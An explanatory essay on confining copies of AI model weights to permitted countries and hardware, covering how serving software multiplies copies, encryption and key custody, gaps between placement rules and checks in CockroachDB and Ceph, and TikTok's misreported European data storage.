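# Restricting where copies of AI model weights are kept, and on what hardware

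## Copies of model weights and what a placement rule can promise

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored in large files. Anyone who can read those files can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without the developer's help, so developers and governments have a reason to care where the files are kept. Storage systems already let data owners set a placement rule, which restricts copies to given locations or hardware. For weights, such a rule could require every copy to stay in one country and on one type of machine. The operator, meaning whoever controls the machines, has to carry out the rule. How effective the rule is depends on how weights are copied in practice and how much of that copying a storage system can detect.

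### How large the files are, and how they multiply

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes each one takes up. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has one trillion. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave the size of its files as 958.52 GB, or about one byte per parameter. Its successor, Kimi K3, uses less space per parameter. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported a size of 1.56 TB. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 TB; scaling factors and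 parts stored at higher precision probably account for the difference.

A hypothetical Model M has one trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights take up 1 TB. Its owner permits three copies, one each on machines m1, m2 and m3, which are all in country A and of the same approved type. The file on a machine's disk and the same weights in that machine's memory count as one copy.

A company that serves a model to many users would have to work to keep the number of copies at three, because ordinary serving software makes more. The master file usually sits in an object store, a cloud service for large files, and the machines that answer requests get the weights from there. According to NVIDIA's *Model Caching*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, every pod (a single running unit of the software) downloads the full model for itself unless operators arrange otherwise.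 Operators can avoid the repeated downloads with a shared volume, or by letting a new worker copy the weights directly from the accelerator memory of a worker that already serves the model (accelerators are the chips, mostly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic).

AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes software that copies the weights to the local disk of each eligible machine before that machine receives traffic. Each deployment gets its own directory, so two deployments of the same model on one machine store the weights twice on the same disk. Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* describes a disk that 2,500 machines can read at once. An inventory of disks would list only one volume, even though thousands of machines might have the weights in memory.

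Accelerator memory holds more copies of the weights than an outsider might guess. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an engineering report on the SGLang serving software, describes a setup in which one worker processes users' prompts and feeds up to four independent instances that generate the answers. Each of the five needs a full set of weights, spread over its own accelerators. A fairly small installation therefore exceeds the limit for Model M even without counting the copies on disk.

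Training adds temporary copies. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how engineers cut the time to send fresh Kimi K2 weights from training machines to serving machines from 53 seconds to 7.2. The faster method required every training process to hold a 32 GB buffer of weights in ordinary memory, purely for speed. The test used 32 training machines with eight accelerators each, so the buffers came to about 8 TB, eight times the size of the model.

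Leftover copies of the weights are another risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat all the protection around a running model, and they recommend destroying the unencrypted originals once the encrypted version is ready for service. When a customer deletes a deployment, the AWS software removes cached weights from the machines it populated. It does not delete snapshots that an administrator took by hand, and a failed machine may go for repair with the weights still on its disk.

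### Encryption, and who has custody

Encryption at rest makes the file on disk unreadable without a key. It does not protect the weights while the model is running, because accelerators need them in readable form. The alternative is to compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge the methods for this too immature for models of this size.

Attestation is a statement, signed with a key in the hardware, about what a machine is and what software it started. The statement often comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator should not be able to access.

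Key release makes decryption depend on attestation. The trusted environment sends its signed statement and a fresh public key to a key service. If the statement passes the check, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so that only the environment can decrypt it, and sends it back.

When weights are encrypted, holding the file is different from having custody, which is the power to read or run the weights. Suppose a server in country B holds Model M in encrypted form and the only key service is in country A. The operator in B has a file it cannot read or run. Now suppose that all three encrypted copies stay in A, but an administrator in B controls the key service. Every file is where the owner wanted it, but B has custody if the administrator can also get hold of one of the files. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, anyone who can edit the key service's access policy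 can decrypt the weights, and a cloud company that hosts the key service can technically do so too, regardless of its policy settings.

Where the encrypted files are kept still matters, because a thief can hold one for years and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cautious approach is to count encrypted files as copies and to ask separately who has custody.

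### The rule, the check, and the gaps between them

Let *C* be the set of machines that hold a copy at a given moment. For a machine *m*, write *place(m)* for the country where it truly stands and *type(m)* for its true hardware. Let *P* be the permitted places and *H* the permitted hardware. The owner wants this to hold at all times:

> **Rule:** for every *m* in *C*, *place(m)* is in *P* and *type(m)* is in *H*.

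No storage system can evaluate that sentence directly. What it has is a set *R* of machines on which it has recorded a copy, plus a node label for each machine, a description of region and hardware that somebody supplied (in databases with placement settings, often the operator, by typing it in). So the software evaluates something else:

> **Check:** for every *m* in *R*, the place label of *m* is in *P* and the hardware label of *m* is in *H*.

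If the check passes but the rule is broken, some machine *x* holds a copy and is in a forbidden place or has forbidden hardware. If *x* is in *R*, at least one of its labels is false, because true labels would have failed the check. If *x* is not in *R*, its copy is unrecorded. Every breach the check misses therefore involves a **false label** or an **unrecorded copy**, so a passed check guarantees the rule when all labels are true and *R* includes all of *C*.

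Model M is also limited to three copies, so the rule needs a separate clause stating that *C* has at most three members. A fourth copy in country A on an approved machine would satisfy the rule as written above. The software can enforce the limit by counting the recorded copies, but the count is unreliable if the record is incomplete.

In the example, m3 would have a false label if it were in country B but still labeled A, perhaps because the operator moved it and nobody updated the entry. An unrecorded copy would be a backup on a machine, m4, that isn't in the placement software's records.

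Neither gap requires bad intent. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on clusters, copies weights to the local disks of machines selected by a hardware label, such as a particular model of NVIDIA GPU, and publishes a count of the available copies. A small program on each machine checks one directory for the files. The download jobs write to a directory that the administrator sets separately, and the two common installation methods have different defaults. If the directories do not match, the program fails to find the downloaded weights, so KServe launches the same download repeatedly and records no finished copy on a machine that has one.

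Serving software also favours availability over strict placement, which is a sensible default for a company mainly concerned with avoiding outages. The AWS system labels machines whose cache is ready and gives them priority for running the model, but it can also run the model elsewhere and load the weights from remote storage. In one configuration of NVIDIA's software, a worker that cannot read the shared cache silently downloads the model from the public Hugging Face site. In both systems, therefore, the list of ready caches is not a reliable list of copies.

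Unlike the first two gaps, the third can arise even when the rule is followed perfectly. **Remote use** means reading or running the weights from a forbidden place while the copy stays in a permitted one. For example, someone in country B logs in to m1 in country A and queries or alters Model M. This does not break the rule, because *C* has not changed, all labels are still true, and the rule does not restrict where users are. But if the rule was meant to keep the model's abilities out of B, it has failed. If the same person saves the weights to a disk in B, that creates an unrecorded copy. An owner who wants to prevent remote use needs a second rule about who may connect, from where, and what they may do.

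### Presence can be proved, absence cannot

An owner who doubts the record can test the machines, which works well for checking that a copy is present. The owner keeps a reference copy, picks blocks of the file at random, and asks for a hash (a short fingerprint) of each block combined with a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answers in advance. If one per cent of the file is missing, a test of 460 random blocks will miss the fault less than one time in a hundred. Correct answers show only that whoever replied could read the weights in time, possibly by fetching them from another machine, so the owner still needs a way to tie the reply to m1.

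Testing the known copies of a model's weights cannot prove that no other copy exists. Suppose the owner knows that m1, m2 and m3 hold copies of Model M, and wants to find out whether somebody has also copied the file from m2 to m4 in country B. Reading a file leaves it unchanged, so the weights on the three known machines are bit-for-bit identical whether or not the extra copy was made. Any test of those weights, however good, gives the same result in both cases, because the extra copy would be on a machine that the owner is not examining. Logs on m2 might show the transfer, but the operator controls m2 and can edit them unless protected hardware keeps them out of the operator's reach.

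The same limit applies to proving deletion. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) states that a server cannot prove by classical means that it kept no secret backup, because ordinary information can be copied without detection. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) makes the same point about encrypted files, since someone who later obtains the key can decrypt a copy of the ciphertext just as well as the original.

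There are two known ways around the limit, but neither helps an owner of weights much. One uses quantum states, which nobody can copy in general. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf scatter test bits among the bits of the message, encoded so that reading a test bit in the wrong way disturbs it. A snooper who reads *k* of the test bits escapes notice with probability 2 to the power −*k*. The scheme catches wholesale copying, but the same paper proves that a snooper who reads only the first bit of a long message will usually go undetected. Later work such as *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025) aims at tests that a server can pass repeatedly to show that nobody has stolen the data, without destroying the data. These schemes all require data in quantum form. Today's accelerators compute on ordinary bits, and once Model M is in that form, anyone with access can copy it undetected.

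The other way assumes a limit on memory. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes that certified deletion on a remote server is impossible without further assumptions, but that a limited version exists if the server's memory is bounded. If m3 has exactly 2 TB of storage, the owner can send it 2 TB of random data and ask for all of it back. If m3 returns everything, it had no room left for the weights. This test covers one machine at one moment, and it works only if the capacity is really 2 TB and the machine had nowhere else to store the file during the test. It can't rule out copies on other machines.

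Evidence that no other copies exist therefore has to come from control over every path by which the weights could have left, not from the known copies. That control has to be continuous because the weights can be copied quickly. LMSYS moved a model the size of M between machines in about seven seconds on a fast internal network, and an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second line would carry it in about 13 minutes. An inspector who comes once a month, or even once a day, would miss most such transfers.

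Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar place from the side of arms-control-style treaties. To oversee how a model is used, they argue, a verifier must know all the running copies and must then apply the oversight to each. They consider several routes to the first condition:

- Keep the weights inside one data centre, or very few, under close monitoring. This takes security that holds against insiders, including the developer itself.
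- Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The chips may not be secure enough to keep the key.
- Compute one small but indispensable part of the model, such as a single layer, in a central monitored site. Scher and Thiergart call this speculative, since it fails if someone can reproduce the missing part.
- Restrict nearly all the AI chips in the world, so that an unknown copy has nothing to run on. Some chips would probably escape.

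They find monitored sites the most promising option, and in 2024 they estimated that making such confinement feasible would take one to five years of work. This ranking fits the argument above, because confinement involves monitoring what leaves a site. Its strictest form is an air-gapped facility, which has no network connection to the outside. Encryption tied to particular chips is instead meant to make any stray copies useless. Both options depend on trusting particular equipment, and neither provides a mathematical proof.

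### Four kinds of operator

How much evidence an owner needs depends on who or what the owner is guarding against, since a false label can come from a typing error or deliberate deception.

A *mistaken* operator wants to follow the rule but gets it wrong, like the KServe administrator with mismatched directories. This operator answers questions truthfully and welcomes automatic alarms. Comparing the record with a scan of the disks, or the labels with a purchase ledger, will usually find the mistake.

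The *cost-cutting* operator wants to save money and has no interest in Model M itself. It is paid to keep three copies on approved machines in country A, but it could cut costs by keeping only two, or by putting the third on cheaper hardware in country B and still labelling it as being in A. Tests of presence work well against this operator because they detect missing copies. The test of location need not be perfect, as long as fooling it would cost the operator more than it would save.

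That reasoning fails if the operator is *dishonest*. Such an operator wants the weights, for itself or for a buyer, and may gain more from them than it could plausibly lose by cheating. It will keep m1, m2 and m3 in perfect order and make its copy on m4. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for this opponent. They assume that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage bucket outside the trusted execution environment, and that the model owner, cloud company and customer each regard the others as possible attackers. Under that assumption, the owner cannot rely on labels and logs from the operator's own software, and must rely instead on hardware that the operator cannot alter, or on guards and walls that the operator does not control.

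An operator *compelled by law* may have signed the contract in good faith before a court or an agency ordered it to hand over the weights or run the model for the state, perhaps with a ban on telling the owner. The order can come from a country other than the one where the machines stand. If the operator of m1 in country A has a parent company in country B, a demand on the parent can lead to remote use of the model without any file being moved. Scher and Thiergart, who plan for well-resourced states as the adversary, say that confinement to a data centre would have to withstand insiders from the country that runs it, and they suggest international collaboration on security for that reason. The operator's honesty does not protect the owner, because the law can override its promises. The owner is protected if the operator is unable to comply because it has no key, no way to get one released,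 and no means of running the model for anyone else.

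## Placement rules in CockroachDB and Ceph

Most placement software is designed for operators who want to follow the rules. CockroachDB is a database that spreads its tables over many machines, and Ceph is an open-source system that stores files and disk images across a cluster of servers. Both let an owner restrict where data is kept and on what hardware, and both then copy, move and repair the data automatically within those restrictions. Ceph is better suited to weights because it handles large objects well. CockroachDB's rules are more explicit, and its maker publishes a list of the ways they can fail.

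### Labels and constraints in CockroachDB

An administrator supplies the labels when starting each machine. Cockroach Labs' *Replication Controls*, part of the documentation from the company behind the database, describes a locality (pairs that run from the widest area to the narrowest), attributes for the machine, and attributes for each disk, such as `ssd` or `hdd`. In the running example, the administrator might start m1 with these settings:

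```
--locality=country=a,site=a1
--attrs=approved
--store=path=/mnt/disk1,attrs=ssd
```

`approved` is the owner's label for the permitted type of machine. The database treats it as arbitrary text and does not verify it.

A constraint refers to these labels. A plus sign requires a label and a minus sign prohibits it, so the rule for Model M could read:

```
ALTER TABLE model_m CONFIGURE ZONE USING
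  num_replicas = 3,
  constraints = '[+country=a, +approved, +ssd]';
```

Square brackets apply the list to every replica. Curly brackets tie a list to a number of replicas, so `'{"+site=a1": 1, "+site=a2": 1, "+site=a3": 1}'` puts one replica at each of three sites. If the numbers add up to less than the total number of replicas, the remaining replicas may go to any machine. For example, if an owner asks for three replicas and specifies country A for only two of them, the database may put the third in country B.

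Spelling matters too, because the database treats `a` and `A` as different places. It rejects a constraint that matches no running machine, which catches most typing errors in the rule. But it doesn't catch a wrong label on one machine if another machine has the right one.

Constraints can apply to the whole cluster, a database, a table, an index or a group of rows, and the narrowest setting overrides broader ones. Once an administrator sets a field on a table, later changes to that field at the database level no longer affect the table. If Model M's owner removed a country from the list for the whole database, a table with its own older list would keep using that country. Cockroach Labs advises most users against manual settings for this reason, and because they are hard to audit.

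The recommended alternative is a super region, a named group of regions. According to Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Region Capabilities Overview*, a regional table whose home region belongs to the group keeps all its replicas inside it. If the machines in country A had region labels, the owner could write:

```
ALTER DATABASE models ADD SUPER REGION "country_a"
  VALUES "a-north", "a-east", "a-west";
```

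A super region covers only geography, so the hardware requirement needs another setting. To keep data available when a whole region fails, a super region needs at least three regions and a matching survival goal. Databases with that goal usually default to five replicas, which conflicts with the limit of three copies set by Model M's owner.

### How the database chooses machines

CockroachDB cuts each table into ranges of at most 512 MiB by default and places every range separately. The owner of Model M would first have to divide the file into rows, because a row cannot be split between ranges. The 1 TB of weights would then fill at least 1,863 ranges, each with its own three replicas.

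Suppose the cluster has five machines:

| Machine | True place | Labels | Matches the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1, m2, m3 | A | `country=a`, `approved`, `ssd` | yes |
| m5 | A | `country=a`, `approved`, `hdd` | no |
| m6 | B | `country=b`, `approved`, `ssd` | no |

For each range, the software discards the machines that do not match and puts each replica on a different one of the remaining machines. Only m1, m2 and m3 match, so each stores every range and therefore a whole copy of the file. With ten matching machines, the ranges would spread over all ten, and each machine would hold about 30 per cent of the file. Because three replicas can be spread over more than three machines, an owner who wants to know exactly which machines to inspect has to give them a label that no other machine carries.

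CockroachDB continues to place replicas after making the first copy. According to Cockroach Labs' *replication layer* documentation, two programs have shared this work since version 26.3. The older one replaces lost replicas and enforces the constraints, while the newer one moves work away from machines with overloaded processors and checks the constraints before each move. To move a replica, the database sends a snapshot of the range to the new machine, which then applies later changes. The database also moves replicas off any disk that is 95 per cent full.

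Pieces of the weights therefore cross the cluster's network without anyone ordering a copy. A security team looking for theft in that traffic has to distinguish it from many legitimate transfers.

If m2 fails, the two surviving replicas of each range still form a majority and the database keeps working. No other machine matches the rule, so Model M stays at two copies until a matching machine joins.

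### Reading the violation report

CockroachDB can report which ranges have too few replicas, too many, or replicas in places that violate the constraints. Cockroach Labs' *Data Domiciling with CockroachDB* demonstrates this report on nine simulated machines, three in each of two American regions and one European region, where the aim is to keep European customers' data on European machines. The report lists violations at first, but shows none within seconds of the administrator adding a super region.

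An empty list shows that the placement matches the settings, but the owner may have wanted something else. By default, a database with several regions keeps non-voting replicas outside a table's home region. These replicas receive every change and serve reads, but don't vote on whether to commit new data. Cockroach Labs blames them for the violations in the demonstration, but the printed settings suggest another cause. For the range shown, the settings require a replica in each of the three regions, so some copies had to be abroad. The violation seems to be that two of the three voting replicas were in Europe when all three belonged in the eastern United States.

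In another demonstration that supports that reading, Cockroach Labs sets up the same nine machines with the default settings and gets a report that shows no violations, even though those defaults place replicas on two continents. Global tables, which the database copies to every region for fast reads, also count as compliant, so an owner who reads only the report could miss both cases.

The report shows violations at a single moment. After a rule changes, misplaced copies remain until the database moves them, and the documented fields do not record when a violation began or ended. Anyone with the right privileges can also change a constraint and later change it back. A report taken afterwards would show no violation, so the owner needs to check frequently and keep a record of setting changes in a log that the operator cannot edit.

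An older version of the report did record when each violation started, but Cockroach Labs' *query replication reports* warns that the queries for that version no longer give correct output. A compliance script written for it may still run but return incorrect results.

### The limits Cockroach Labs documents

Cockroach Labs calls its procedure necessary but not sufficient for keeping data in a region. One reason is that the database may override placement settings to prevent data loss. This seems to conflict with *Replication Controls*, which states that the database adds no new replicas when no machine matches the settings. The documentation does not say when an override would happen, so it is safer for an owner to assume that placement settings may not always hold.

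For weights, this order of priorities should be reversed. An owner who keeps a master file in a vault can replace a lost copy, but has no sure way to recall one that has reached a forbidden country. The simplest remedy is to build the cluster only from permitted machines. Then, even if the placement rules are overridden, no copy can land on a forbidden machine, provided the machines' labels are accurate.

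CockroachDB also keeps a directory of where each range begins and ends, which it synchronises between machines in different regions regardless of placement rules. This directory can contain values from indexed columns. In one of the sample reports from Cockroach Labs, the encoded starting point of a range contains the word "amsterdam", taken from a customer table indexed by city. This is a real concern for personal data, but it matters little for Model M because its owner can index the rows by block number, which reveals little more than the number of blocks.

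Logs can leak data in a similar way, though Cockroach Labs says that most user data in a region's logs belongs to that region. Administrators can set the logs to strip out raw data, and should do this before loading any weights, in case the software logs their values along with the commands.

These limits exist because Cockroach Labs originally built the features for performance. A replica in the wrong region slows some queries, and the database can move it later. But if an owner is trying to confine a model, one complete copy in the wrong place is a failure even if the database later moves it.

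### How Ceph computes a location

According to Ceph's *CRUSH Maps*, an algorithm called CRUSH calculates each object's location from a map of the cluster and a rule, rather than looking it up in a central list. Any client with the current map calculates the same location and can directly contact the right storage program, called an OSD. There is usually one OSD for each drive.

The map is a tree with drives at the ends of the branches and hosts, racks, data centres and regions above them. Each drive has a weight, normally its capacity, and each branch has the total weight of the drives below it.

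To store a file, Ceph splits it into objects, commonly of 4 MiB, so Model M would become about 240,000 objects. Ceph hashes each object's name to assign the object to a placement group, and CRUSH then chooses drives for the whole group. At every branching of the tree, CRUSH makes a pseudo-random draw for each branch and chooses the branch with the highest draw. In the current standard method, the draw is ln(*u*)/*w*, where *u* is a number between 0 and 1 derived from a hash of the group and the branch, and *w* is the branch's weight. A branch with twice the weight of another is therefore chosen twice as often.

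Rules can also restrict placement by device class, a word attached to each drive. For Model M, an administrator could write:

```
rule model_m {
    id 3
    type replicated
    step take country-a class approved
    step chooseleaf firstn 0 type host
    step emit
}
```

The administrator then applies the rule to a pool, Ceph's term for a collection of data with common settings, and sets the pool to three replicas. A drive has only one class, so `approved` has to stand for both the right server and the right disk.

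The `take` step sets where in the tree the search begins. Ceph keeps a "shadow" tree for each class, containing only the drives of that class. SUSE's *Stored data management* shows a rule that starts at `default~ssd`, and the equivalent here would be `country-a~approved`. This tree excludes machine m6, which is listed under country B, and m5, whose drives are not in the class.

The `chooseleaf` step picks different hosts using the draws described above, and one drive on each. The zero means it picks as many hosts as the pool has replicas. Since only m1, m2 and m3 are available, every placement group gets all three. The `emit` step then returns the result.

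If m2 fails, CRUSH returns two drives instead of three. It searches only below the starting point, so it does not replace the missing drive with one in country B. This restriction is firmer than CockroachDB's, although an administrator can still change the rule or the map.

The map depends on the operator as well. A drive's location comes from a line in a configuration file or from a script, and one of Ceph's sample scripts reads the rack name from a text file. When an OSD starts, it compares the map with this information and updates the map if they differ. This check, which the documentation describes as verifying the location, only compares one record with another.

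Ceph automatically classifies drives as `hdd`, `ssd` or `nvme`, but an administrator can replace that class with any word, and the change survives restarts. Ceph doesn't automatically classify servers or accelerators, so an administrator must set the `approved` class for Model M by hand.

### What happens when a label is false

Suppose m2 fails and the operator replaces it with m7, a spare machine in country B. To save time, a technician copies m2's start-up settings, including `country=a`, so m7 matches the rule in CockroachDB. Every range is short of a replica, so CockroachDB copies all 1,863 ranges to m7. This puts a complete copy of Model M in country B, which the rule was meant to prevent.

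Before m7 joined, the report listed every range of Model M as having too few replicas. Afterwards that list is empty, and so is the list of violations, because m7's labels meet every constraint. Ceph would fill m7 in the same way if Ceph's configuration placed m7 under country A and m7's drives had the approved class.

According to Cockroach Labs, a node's only information about its location is the text supplied at start-up, and the database cannot confirm that the text is true. The database does measure network delays between localities, and uses them to decide which replica should coordinate reads. A large delay between m7 and its supposed neighbours might make an administrator suspicious, but the documentation does not describe comparing delays with labels.

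Some labels deserve more trust than others because the operator depends on them. Ceph's map exists mainly to spread replicas over different racks and power supplies, so that one failure does not destroy them all. An operator who enters the wrong rack puts the stored data at risk, but entering the wrong country does no such damage and may save money. So an operator's good record of keeping data safe is weak evidence that its country labels are right.

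The owner can withhold the credentials a machine needs to join the cluster until someone has inspected the machine, though the operator could move it later. Any further evidence of location has to come from outside these systems. The storage networks Storj and Filecoin make some use of internet addresses, and some servers hold a location tag in hardware.

### Copies outside the rule

A placement rule applies to a table in CockroachDB or a pool in Ceph, so it does not cover copies of the same weights stored elsewhere. If a user copies Model M into a new CockroachDB table, the new table inherits the database's settings, not the original table's constraints. In Ceph, a copy in another pool follows that pool's rule. The software records where both copies are, but not that they contain Model M. Setting the restriction for the whole database, or for every pool, covers most such copies.

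Backups are a larger gap. CockroachDB's violation report shows whether a range is excluded from backups, and in the sample from Cockroach Labs it is not, but the report doesn't show where the backups are stored. An operator can also take a snapshot of an entire disk or virtual machine from underneath the database. CockroachDB has no record of these snapshots, unlike the ones it sends between its own machines, which become replicas it tracks.

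Serving software's caches matter most for weights. The machines that run Model M may be outside the storage cluster, where the placement rule does not apply. Even if CockroachDB or Ceph places every replica correctly, normal use of the model creates full copies that they do not control. The owner needs a separate list of the machines allowed to read the weights, with credentials that work only on those machines.

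### Finding the cheapest permitted placement

CockroachDB and Ceph find machines that satisfy a rule but do not look for the cheapest ones. *Security-Aware Allocation of Replicated Data in Distributed Storage Systems* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. The owner describes acceptable nodes by provider, location, encryption and other attributes, and can combine conditions, for example "if provider 1 manages the node, it must be a cloud node". Other constraints cover how items are placed relative to one another.

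In the paper's example, a hospital must place seven collections of data (14 items counting replicas) on ten nodes. It can require that insurance and clinical records never share a node, because the combination is sensitive, or that each replica of a collection be stored on a different node.

An owner of model weights could use this to require that the encrypted file and its decryption key never be on the same node, which a list of permitted regions cannot do. However, one provider may run several nodes, so it could have the key on one and the weights on another without violating the constraint. To prevent that, the owner would also have to require different providers for the two items, which the paper's language allows.

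The calculation uses a variable *a*(*i*, *z*) that equals 1 if item *i* goes to node *z*, and 0 otherwise. A solver then minimises the total cost:

> sum over all *i* and *z* of *a*(*i*, *z*) × size(*i*) × price(*z*)

Each item must go to exactly one acceptable node, and the placement must meet all the other constraints. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues implemented the method with OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software.

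Their invented price list can be used for Model M. Suppose its owner wants three copies on separate cloud nodes in the EU. Four nodes qualify, at $10, $25, $40 and $55 per gigabyte. The cheapest three together cost $75 per gigabyte, or $75,000 for 1,000 GB.

The method takes the attributes as given. One of them is explicitly the *declared* availability, and the model never tests whether a node is really in the EU. In a cloud, a "node" may even be a storage plan, whose location is the seller's statement of where its data is kept.

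Minimising cost makes false labels more dangerous. The same price list has an American cloud node at $30 per gigabyte. If its provider labelled it European, the solver would choose it over the $40 node and report a saving of $10,000. A provider with cheap machines in the wrong country would therefore have a reason to mislabel them, and a solver that was better at minimising cost would pick those machines more reliably.

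## TikTok's European data and the limits of an operator's word

Throughout an inquiry that began in 2021, TikTok told its European privacy regulator that it kept no European user data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted this was wrong. The regulator had based its inquiry on the operator's own statement of where the data was kept, so it was in much the same position as an owner of model weights who relies on node labels.

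TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance and has its main European office in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) only if the data remains equivalently protected there. The European Commission has not recognised China as providing that protection. TikTok therefore relied on standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms that bind the recipient of the data, and on its own security measures.

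### What TikTok said, and what it corrected

According to the summary of the Data Protection Commission's decision (2025), TikTok originally told the regulator that European users' data was stored on servers in Singapore and the United States, and that staff of ByteDance companies in China accessed it remotely. The regulator knew about this remote access, which was the subject of its inquiry. Users knew less, because until December 2022 TikTok's European privacy policy neither named China nor mentioned that staff there could read their data.

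The sequence in 2025 comes from a press statement by the Data Protection Commission (2025), the summary, and PPC Land's *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer*, a trade-press account of the full decision:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | TikTok discovers that servers in China have held some European data. On the 21st, the regulator sends its draft decision to other European authorities. |
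| 21 March | TikTok moves the data to Singapore. |
| 26 March | TikTok deletes the copies in China. |
| 9 April | TikTok tells the regulator that its evidence was wrong. |
| 30 April | The regulator adopts its decision on remote access. |
| 2 May | The regulator announces fines of €530 million. |
| 4 July | The regulator opens a second inquiry, into storage in China. |

According to Dawn's *EU fines TikTok $600m over ‘China data transfer’* (2025), TikTok said it had found the error, which it called "a technical issue", through Project Clover, its data security programme for Europe, and had promptly informed the regulator. Between March 2021 and July 2024, TikTok had given the regulator six assessments of its transfers to China without correcting the claim about storage.

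A "technical issue" could mean that a server had the wrong location label, or that TikTok's inventory did not list a copy. In either case, the regulator's information about where the data was stored left out a country.

The copies in China had been deleted two weeks before TikTok reported the problem. Quick deletion is good for users, but it left the regulator with no original copies to examine. To establish how much data had been there, for how long, and who had read it, an investigator would have to rely on logs and other records that TikTok controlled. TikTok's spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen the data. That may well be true, but the earlier error also came from TikTok.

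The false statement also narrowed the inquiry. Because TikTok had said it transferred data only through remote access, the April 2025 decision did not consider storage, and the €530 million in fines did not cover it. A second inquiry will examine whether the storage was lawful and whether TikTok met its duty to cooperate with the regulator, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025).

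### Reading data from a permitted server

The fines were for a different fault. TikTok was fined €485 million for letting staff in China read European data without showing that the data had equivalent protection there, and €45 million for not telling users about this access.

According to PPC Land, employees applied for access to data through an approval process that depended on how sensitive the data was. Permissions went to particular roles, generally lasted no more than 12 months, and covered only what the job required. Employees in China then signed in to an internal application or database and worked with records held in Singapore or the United States. In October 2021, TikTok listed 26 companies in China whose staff could have such access, and a year later it listed 16.

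Even if TikTok's statement about storage had been true, this access would have been remote use, which a rule against keeping copies in China would not have covered. People usually want such a rule to keep data away from anyone a particular government can command, and the Chinese government can command an employee who reads a record in China, wherever the server is.

TikTok disputed this last step, arguing that Chinese authorities have no lawful power to demand data stored outside China. The regulator replied that remote access caused computers in China to process the data. It also pointed to TikTok's own legal assessment, which had found that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, fell short of EU standards. TikTok had to show that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's, and it had failed to do so. The regulator therefore did not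 need to find that anyone had handed data to the Chinese state.

According to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal note *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局？*, the Irish High Court judge in the case reasoned that viewing data remotely may load it into the memory of the employee's computer, where the processor handles it for a time, and that this counts as processing even if nobody saves a file. On that view, remote reading briefly creates a copy in the forbidden country, but placement software would not record it.

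### What the fine and the orders achieved

Besides fining TikTok, the regulator ordered it to suspend the transfers within six months. TikTok appealed in May 2025. In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, High Court judge Rory Mulcahy (2025) explained that an appeal automatically postpones payment of a fine but not a suspension order, so TikTok had to ask for a stay. TikTok said that compliance would cost billions of euros that it could not recover if it won. The regulator answered that further transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk.

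Mulcahy granted the stay in November 2025. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes his reasoning that the evidence of TikTok's loss was "robust", whereas "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain". The Supreme Court dismissed the regulator's appeal on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

In the main judgment, on 3 June 2026, Mulcahy upheld both findings against TikTok, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. He held that a company that sends data abroad must adequately assess the protection there, and that a regulator can find a breach by identifying a gap in that assessment, without making its own study of foreign law. But he also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained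 why Project Clover's privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. He cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the regulator. The regulator was reconsidering the ban by the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

Nearly five years after the inquiry began, the suspension order had therefore never taken effect. TikTok had not paid the fine by September 2026 either. Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine before it becomes payable. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the regulator's fines on all companies at about €4.5 billion, of which it had received barely €20 million.

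The inquiry may have changed TikTok's conduct more than the fine did. TikTok rewrote its privacy policy, reduced the number of Chinese companies with access to European users' data, and began Project Clover while the inquiry was under way, before it was fined. Nobody can say how much of this it would have done without the inquiry.

TikTok mainly replied that the decision punished old practices. In *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers*, Christine Grahn (2025), TikTok's head of public policy for Europe, described Project Clover as a €12 billion programme that stores European data by default in a separate enclave. Staff in China cannot see phone numbers, email addresses or IP addresses held there, and software removes identifying details from the other data before they can read it. NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, monitors the controls around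 the clock. Grahn also said that TikTok had never received a request for European data from the Chinese authorities or given them any. She objected that thousands of companies use the same contractual clauses as TikTok.

Some of this reply is persuasive, because an outside monitor with continuous access provides much better evidence than a letter to a regulator, and Project Clover did find the misplaced data. The claim about Chinese requests is weaker evidence, since a company under a secrecy order might have to say the same thing. The contractual clauses have a similar limit, because they bind the companies that sign them but not the state where they operate.

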